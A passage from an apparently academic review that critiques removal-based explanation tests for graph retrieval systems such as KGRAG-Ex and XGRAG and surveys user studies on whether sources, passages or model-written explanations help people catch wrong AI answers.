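*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) applies removal tests to a medical knowledge graph with 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges. The system finds the shortest path between the entities in a question and turns it into text for the generator. It then removes one node, edge or triple at a time. The questions are multiple-choice, so a changed answer is easy to detect.

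In their example, a baby's kidneys did not form, which left too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios) and therefore underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia). The question is whether this is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The system retrieves two triples, which connect the lungs and the fluid through a further condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn (PPHN):

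(pulmonary hypoplasia, is risk factor for, PPHN)

(PPHN, has risk factor, oligohydramnios)

With both triples, the model chooses "association". The removals have these effects:

| Removed | Text that remains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| PPHN | Two fragments, each missing one of its terms | Sequence |
| "Has risk factor" | The first triple, and two terms with nothing connecting them | Sequence |
| The second triple | The first triple, complete | Association |

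KGRAG-Ex reports to the user that PPHN was the most important condition for answering the question, but the table gives reason to doubt this. Both removals that changed the answer left broken text, while the removal that left a complete statement had no effect. The answer may have changed because the text was broken, not because the medical fact was missing. Replacing the node with another condition would be a better test because the sentences would stay intact.

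The word "important" is also misleading here. Doctors call this chain of events the Potter sequence, so "sequence" is the correct answer, and removing the supposedly most important evidence corrected a mistake. A removal test can show that a unit affects the answer, but not whether the unit improves it.

Balanos and colleagues report that in 128 examples from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, removing a triple had the most influence in 57, removing a node in 41 and removing an edge in 30. For 37 examples from the broader MMLU test, the figures were 23, 6 and 8. A triple contains more text than a node or an edge, so one would expect removing it to have the most influence more often, whether or not the models use the graph's structure. The figures also don't show how often removals changed the answers.

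The graph method needed 19 or 20 model calls per question, compared with 61 to 65 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes pieces of ordinary text. But Balanos and colleagues set RAG-Ex to remove five tokens at a time, which produces many small units. Removing whole passages would take only one call per passage, so the difference comes largely from the size of the units.

Labels can help show which kinds of evidence matter most, because every node has a type, such as disease or medication. Changed answers most often involved diseases, symptoms and body parts, but diseases are also the most common type, at 31% of the nodes. To show that the model is especially sensitive to diseases, Balanos and colleagues would have to divide the number of changed answers for each type by the number of removals of that type.

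### Nodes and edges compared with words and sentences

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, object that Balanos and colleagues never scored the quality of their explanations. XGRAG removes each node or edge of a retrieved subgraph in turn and measures how much the answer's embedding moves:

importance(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, aₚ)

Here a₀ is the original answer, aₚ is the answer without unit p, and sim is cosine similarity. Li and colleagues then divide each importance by the largest one for that question.

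This last step can hide the fact that an answer doesn't depend on the evidence, because the most influential node always scores 1, even if its influence is negligible. If three removals have importances of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.16, their final scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If the model answers from memory and only its wording varies, the importances might be 0.020, 0.010 and 0.004, but the final scores would be the same.

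Li and colleagues tested XGRAG with five open models of four to eight billion parameters, on stories and articles from NarrativeQA, FairyTaleQA and TriviaQA. The baseline was RAG-Ex, which here removed single words or sentences. For the table, they counted a unit as relevant if its embedding was close enough to that of the model's answer. F1 measures how well each method picks out the relevant units, and MRR measures how near the top it ranks the most relevant one. The last column shows how much the top tenth of the method's ranking overlaps with the top tenth by relevance.

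| Units removed | F1 | MRR | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (RAG-Ex) | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Sentences (RAG-Ex) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Nodes (XGRAG) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Edges (XGRAG) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

Li and colleagues report a 14.81% improvement, which is the difference in F1 between nodes and words. They also say that their method performs best on every measure, but sentences outperform edges in the last column.

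The scores measure whether influential units resemble the answer, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A decisive unit need not resemble the answer. If the question is whether the director of *Inception* also directed *Interstellar*, the answer is "yes", which does not resemble the node "Christopher Nolan". The measure probably also favours nodes over words, because a node name such as "Gold Watch" has the same form as a short answer, while most words in a passage do not.

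The "Gold Watch" node comes from the paper's main example, a question about what Della's gift to Jim is made of in O. Henry's story *The Gift of the Magi*. The model answers "Gold watch". Removing the node "Della" makes the model invent an answer, and removing "Gold Watch" produces what Li and colleagues call an incorrect answer. They take these results as confirmation that XGRAG found the key evidence. But the original answer is also wrong, because Della buys a platinum chain for the watch Jim already owns. The test may well have identified what the answer depended on, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the evidence supports the answer.

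XGRAG's advantage over RAG-Ex doesn't show that structure makes dependence easier to test, because the two methods differ in the size of the units and in which units count as relevant, as well as in the form of the evidence. The choice of unit matters a great deal: using sentences as the unit of removal raises RAG-Ex's MRR from 0.23 to 0.61, not far below the 0.65 for edges. A fairer experiment would write each triple as one sentence, give the same facts to the same model in both forms, and remove the same fact from each. If the results were equally good, the benefit would come from dividing the evidence into separate facts, which is also possible without a graph.

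For the test, Li and colleagues also withheld text passages from the generator to reduce noise. LightRAG, the system on which they built XGRAG, can supply both passages and graph data. If the generator received both, removing the "Gold Watch" node would leave any passage that mentions the watch, so the answer might stay the same even though the model had used the node.

Duplicates within the graph cause the same problem. XGRAG therefore merges nodes such as "Watch" and "The Watch" before it removes anything. On the story of Goldilocks, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41 without this step. This result comes from one story and one model, but it suggests how much redundant evidence can distort a test that removes units one at a time.

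### Comparing with random removals

Removing any item disturbs the system, so a changed answer is better evidence of dependence if removing other items has less effect. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* includes this control in an experiment with AI agents that explore a graph, answer a question and cite the entities they used. The researchers deleted the cited entities and had the agent start again. In another run, they deleted an equal number of uncited items at random. They left out five of their 30 questions because the model could answer them without retrieval.

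The table gives the number of correct answers out of 25 for three versions of the agent. The first cites freely, the second has to submit valid evidence before it answers, and the third may cite only entities it has visited.

| Graph available | Free citation | Evidence first | Visited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Without the cited entities | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Without random uncited items | 21 | 19 | 20 |
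| Only the cited entities | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Removing the cited entities lowered accuracy far more than removing other entities, which is good evidence that the answers depended on them, even with so few questions. Yet each version still answered eight to ten questions correctly without the cited entities. Other parts of the graph may have contained the same facts, or the models may have memorized more than the first check revealed.

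The last row shows that the cited entities were often not enough for a correct answer. The two versions with stricter citation rules did much worse than the first when limited to their cited entities. The agents also ran a new search on the altered graph, so a wrong answer may mean that the agent could no longer find the evidence, not that the evidence was insufficient.

Even a well-controlled removal doesn't show how the model reasoned. Suppose the model stops answering "yes" to the *Inception* question when the triple naming the director of *Interstellar* is missing. It may have followed both films to their director, or it may answer "yes" whenever the same name appears beside both films. Since both explanations predict this result, a tester could distinguish them by changing that triple so that Nolan produced *Interstellar* and someone else directed it.

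### Removing the graph altogether

Some studies remove the whole graph instead of single units. Nasir and colleagues report that in Ahmad and Khan's *Evaluating GraphRAG for Traceable and Interpretable Question Answering* (2026), removing graph retrieval left the answers just as accurate by lexical measures but eliminated all traceable evidence.

Lexical measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference, so they can miss a serious error. If the reference is "The Magic Flute premiered in Vienna in 1791" and the model writes "1787" instead, seven of the eight words still match. Ahmad and Khan themselves found that these measures correlate only weakly with how well the graph supports an answer. Stable scores could also mean that the model already knew the answers or found them in other text. If the graph supplies the trace, removing the graph also removes the trace, whether or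 not the answer depended on the graph.

The result for *PAGE-RAG* (2026), a system for questions about whole books, fits the explanation that other text can substitute for what is removed. Removing the graph's paths and structural hints reduced accuracy only from 90.1% to 87.9%, while removing text retrieval reduced it to 58.2%. In *GraphLoom* (2026), which combines images with graph knowledge, removing all the graph knowledge lowered exact-match accuracy by 2.4 points but raised the hallucination rate by 4.8 points, so accuracy alone would have understated the effect.

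Graphs matter more in some other systems. *mKG-RAG* (2025) reports that replacing graph retrieval with text chunks lowered accuracy by 8.1% and 7.5% on two sets of questions about images. Whether an answer depends on a graph varies with the system and the question, so a readable trace does not show that dependence unless someone has tested for it.

### Calculating dependence instead of testing it

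Structure has a clearer advantage when a database computes the answer and records the triples it used, as in the system of El Amrani and Galárraga. Suppose the record is

(id₁ ⊗ id₂) + id₃

The answer then needs either id₃ or both of the other triples, so it disappears only if id₃ and at least one of the others are missing. The same kind of redundancy was hidden in the five rainfall documents, but here the formula shows it without anyone having to run 32 combinations. Unlike a language model, the database can't draw on training data, and removing a triple doesn't leave a broken sentence in its input.

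This works only if the graph contains the needed facts and the query captures the question. KAG, for example, turns to text retrieval when its graph yields no result. According to figures cited by El Amrani and Galárraga, it answered from retrieved subgraphs in 33% of cases on HotpotQA, 34% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 18% on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions.

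## Whether people judge answers better when shown the evidence

Only someone who can rerun the system can do a removal test. Most readers have only the answer and whatever the screen shows beside it. A match record, citation or passage helps them only if they look at it and, as a result, accept more right answers or reject more wrong ones.

Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts a wrong answer. Rejecting right answers is also a problem, since a reader who rejected every answer would never over-rely but would get nothing from the system.

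### How often people open the sources

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some of its search results, with links to the sources. People rarely click these links, though many searches aren't worth checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a source link on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary, and clicked an ordinary result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. That difference may arise because summaries appear for questions that need less reading anyway.

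Chatbot users check references somewhat more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was high, and people often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even when the chatbot's references were less accurate than those of other chatbots.

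People say they are more careful than this. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and 14 said they always did. The other 947 said they sometimes did, which could mean once a month or nearly always. In separate interviews with eight users, people wanted sources but admitted they might not check them when in a hurry. They preferred designs that showed the relevant excerpt next to the claim.

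People seem to open the evidence more often when it is closer to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowd workers assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, with two documents for each claim available in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies the paper cites, which used links to outside pages, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. Convenience may not explain the whole difference, because the task was to assess the AI, and the documents were the obvious way to do it.

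An explanation can make people less likely to read the evidence. In the same experiment, 83% of participants who saw only the verdict and the system's level of certainty opened all the documents, compared with 55% or 57% of those who also saw a written explanation, depending on its type.

In Mi and Jiang's (2019) study, *Understanding the Interpretability of Search Result Summaries*, 40 people judged 1,252 search results. They were less likely to open a result if they didn't understand why the search engine had retrieved it. The labels in a match record could supply that reason and encourage people to open the document, or they could make opening it seem unnecessary.

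### Checking answers against passages or explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge answers when they look at the evidence. They took three articles about threatened animals from the website The Conversation and had a language model extract five details from each, such as the location of the study, the technology used and the main finding. The model made no mistakes, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers as well. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

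The participants were 162 Americans without special expertise, divided into three equal groups. Each person judged 15 answers. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the answer and the detail in question. The third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
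| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting information (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

People shown the passages took over a quarter less time than those shown the whole article, and found the work less demanding. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. Since 70% of the answers were right, people should have accepted about that many, but those shown explanations accepted far more.

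Irons and colleagues show the share of wrong answers that people caught only in a chart, but the table gives a good estimate. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers that they rejected. Then

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3w

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

w = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

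With the whole article, this is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6, or about 0.74. The next table gives the results for all three groups.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

People given explanations missed more than half the errors. Their overall accuracy was still close to that of the other groups because most of the answers were right, and they accepted nearly all of those.

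Overall accuracy could be even more misleading for a system that makes fewer mistakes. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, and people still accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates, the explanation group would be right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the group shown the whole article and 84% for the group shown passages. But a person who accepted every answer without reading anything would also be right 95% of the time. Testing whether evidence helps people catch errors therefore requires counting the wrong answers they reject.

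However, people who saw the passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those who had the whole article. The extra rejections were mostly of answers that combined several points, such as lists of threats to an animal. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. For simple answers, such as a location, the type of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For more complex answers, people were significantly more accurate with the whole article than with an explanation. Their accuracy with passages was between the two, but the gap between passages and the whole article could be due to chance.

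The poor result for explanations is partly due to how the researchers produced them. They prompted the model to justify each answer, although for some wrong answers it explained the mistake instead. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. They had reason to expect an independent check, but often got an argument for a wrong answer. A model that argued both sides might do less harm.

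The results also apply only to people who look at the evidence. Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's responses on an article if the participant never opened the whole text, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. If most readers never open the passages, readers would catch a much smaller share of errors in practice.

In the fact-checking experiment, where everyone could read the evidence, explanations did not clearly affect how often people relied on the AI. Warren and colleagues made half of the AI's verdicts wrong. Participants chose to use 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39% when the explanation justified the verdict and 32% when it described the system's uncertainty.

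An explanation may therefore do less harm when people see it with the evidence than when they see it instead of the evidence. The two experiments don't prove this, since they used different tasks. In the fact-checking experiment, people could either use the verdict or do more research, so some who declined a wrong verdict may not have recognised the error. That experiment also had no group without access to the evidence.

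### Truthful explanations and misleading ones

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found a much more favourable result for explanations. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to 30 questions and asked which answer in each pair they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant passages that covered the question well. The other drew on passages about only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory. The workers then judged each pair again with an explanation of each answer.

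Without explanations, they chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. With explanations, they chose it in 165. In 69 cases, a worker switched from the worse answer to the better one. There were three types of explanation, each used in 100 comparisons:

| Explanation | What it showed for the better answer | Switches to the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | Links from each statement to a passage | 27 |
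| Source attribution | A list of supporting passages | 23 |
| Information coverage | A note that the answer covered several aspects | 19 |

Every explanation was truthful. Answers from the model's memory came with an explanation that they had no traceable origin or verifiable references. Answers that covered only one aspect came with keywords for what might be missing. The workers hardly had to assess the evidence because the weakness was already described in the explanation. The study therefore shows that people often follow an accurate warning, but it doesn't show what they do when an explanation wrongly presents a poor answer as well supported.

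Irons and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people would follow that too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the increase from 84 to 165. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, so part of the change could come from a second look. Six of the 21 workers completed all the tasks, supplying 180 of the 300 comparisons. The workers also reported which answer they trusted, not which was correct, and an answer from a model's memory may be correct.

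People shown explanations still failed to choose the better answer in 135 comparisons. Their comments show that they sometimes preferred the other answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. On questions such as which Marvel film is best, some considered sources irrelevant.

Sources can also affect people who don't read them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced over-reliance on incorrect answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues report that participants in that study clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They suggest that much of the benefit may have come from how credible the sources looked, since the study's researchers had chosen good ones. If so, links to unreliable pages with respectable names might increase trust without good reason.

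In a second part of their work on chatbots, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one answer each. Some screenshots had source icons, some had a statement of the chatbot's confidence and some had neither. The screenshots were static, so nobody could open the sources. People trusted answers with icons or simple confidence labels more than answers with confidence percentages, but the effects were small, and ratings often did not differ from those for an answer with no indicator.

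People also struggled to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect answers at 3.63. One incorrect answer gave a starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, that was five times too high. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the icons and confidence statements no longer affected their trust. An indicator that people can't investigate seems to do little to help them find errors.

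### Explained search results

Researchers tested explanations of search results before AI answers became common. *Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust* (Ramos and Eickhoff, 2020) comes closest to testing a match record. It used a search engine that ranked results with BM25 and showed a coloured bar beside each one. The bar was divided according to how much each query word had contributed to the result's score, so it accurately reflected the basis for the ranking.

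Three groups of 50 crowd workers searched a collection of aerospace papers for the structural problems of high-speed flight and then took a quiz. Searches took an average of 85.9 seconds for the group that saw only titles, 70.7 for the group that saw titles and abstracts, and 67.6 for the group that saw titles, abstracts and bars. People who saw the bars found it much clearer why one result ranked above another, but they did no better on the quiz.

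The quiz may not have been sensitive enough to detect a benefit. People who failed could search again and retake it up to three times, and Ramos and Eickhoff left out anyone who failed all four attempts. About a minute of searching is also very little time to learn about aerospace engineering.

Survey participants who saw the bars along with titles and abstracts agreed more strongly that the ranking corresponded to how trustworthy the results were than those who saw only titles and abstracts. BM25 measures word matches, not trustworthiness, so the bars apparently misled people about the ranking even though they represented it accurately. This should worry designers of match records.

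Later studies confirm that people like such displays, but show less about whether the displays improve their judgements. In *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2022), a system with similar bars scored 0.67 for explainability, compared with 0.44 for one without them. People using the bars viewed fewer documents per query (2.9 instead of 3.8) but took slightly longer over the whole task (12.0 minutes instead of 11.4). Chios and Verberne (2021), in *Helping results assessment by adding explainable elements*, showed the weight of each query word in a doughnut chart, along with the most relevant passage from each document. People rated this page as more explainable and easier to assess than an ordinary results page, but these ratings do not measure whether they chose better documents.

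Short descriptions of content helped much more in *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The paper presents GenEx, a model that describes in a few words which aspect of a query a document covers. For a document retrieved for "Obamacare", the description might be "impacts on medicare tax". Before building the model, the researchers tested whether good descriptions would help.

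In one experiment, crowd workers read a description of what someone wanted to know about a topic and chose one of five documents, each a section of the same Wikipedia article. They chose correctly 66% of the time with ordinary search snippets and 91% of the time when a short phrase appeared beside each snippet. They also took less time with the phrases, by either 22% or 35%, as the paper's text and table give different figures.

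This is encouraging for labelled indexes, because the phrases were about as short as labels. But the researchers made the phrases from the section headings, not with GenEx or any other model, and each heading also defined what the person in the task was looking for. The phrase beside the right section was therefore bound to fit, whereas real labels can be wrong, missing or too broad.

HyPE's category paths helped people much less in Lee and colleagues' test. The tasks differed, but the type of label probably matters too. A section heading distinguishes one part of an article from the others, whereas several results for the same question may share a broad category.

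### Label matches beside an AI answer

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people judge an AI answer more accurately when they see a list of label matches beside it. The students who predicted a dense retriever's rankings from its features did not judge any answers.

The closest study is *Improving Attributed Long-form Question Answering with Intent Awareness* (Zhao, Naik and colleagues, 2026). In its system, a language model labels each citation in a long scientific report with its purpose, such as "background" or "uses", and adds a short reason. Twenty people read reports on questions of their own. Those whose reports had the labels felt more confident that they knew what they would learn from a cited paper. Their average rating was 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw supporting snippets without the labels.

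Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the readers were right about the cited papers or could spot a mistake in the report. The model also wrote the two groups' reports in different ways, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. These labels describe why the model cites a paper, not which parts of a question matched which document. In that respect they are closer to the model-written explanations that Irons and colleagues tested than to a record of those matches.

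The results for passages apply only partly to match records. Both help readers find relevant text without recommending that they accept the answer, and Irons and colleagues suspect that such a recommendation made people who were shown explanations less critical. But a label is much shorter than a passage and leaves out the passage's claims about the subject.

Suppose the model answers that Melbourne Beach received 15.28 inches of rain from Tropical Storm Fay. Document 565 matches the labels "Melbourne Beach", "Tropical Storm Fay" and "Rain" whether or not that figure is correct. Readers can't detect the error from the labels alone, but they can if they see the sentence that gives the correct figure, 25.28 inches.

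Labels could expose some of the wrong answers in Irons and colleagues' experiment. One answer placed a study of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta, Canada. The study took place in Scotland, so a correct location label would contradict the answer. Another answer claimed that feeding the birds' predators had raised breeding success by 35%, when the article reported 130% more chicks per hen. Labels for place, species and theme would be the same with either figure, so they would not reveal this error. Labels are thus most useful for checking simple facts that could themselves be labels, but the type of support made little difference to accuracy on such answers.

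Showing the text behind a label may partly overcome this weakness. In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) had 200 people check genre labels that software had assigned to films. Participants read a plot summary and decided whether the film belonged to all the selected genres. In some versions of the display, they could also see how confident the software was, or click on a genre to highlight the sentences that had most influenced the software's choice. Both features improved participants' judgements, but the highlighted sentences helped them more in rejecting wrong labels.

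A match record could work the same way. Clicking on "Rain" would show the sentences about rain in document 565, so the reader would see both the figure for Melbourne Beach and the mentions of Hurricane Gustav, which the label alone doesn't distinguish. This would make the record more like the passages that Irons and colleagues tested, although a highlighted sentence can distract from a relevant one that the software missed.

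A direct experiment would show people the same AI answers with labels, passages, both or neither. Some wrong answers should contradict a label, and others should be wrong only in a detail that no label contains. Some records should include a document that matches the labels but doesn't answer the question, such as document 246. The researchers could then count how many errors each group caught, how many right answers it rejected and how often people opened the documents when they didn't have to.
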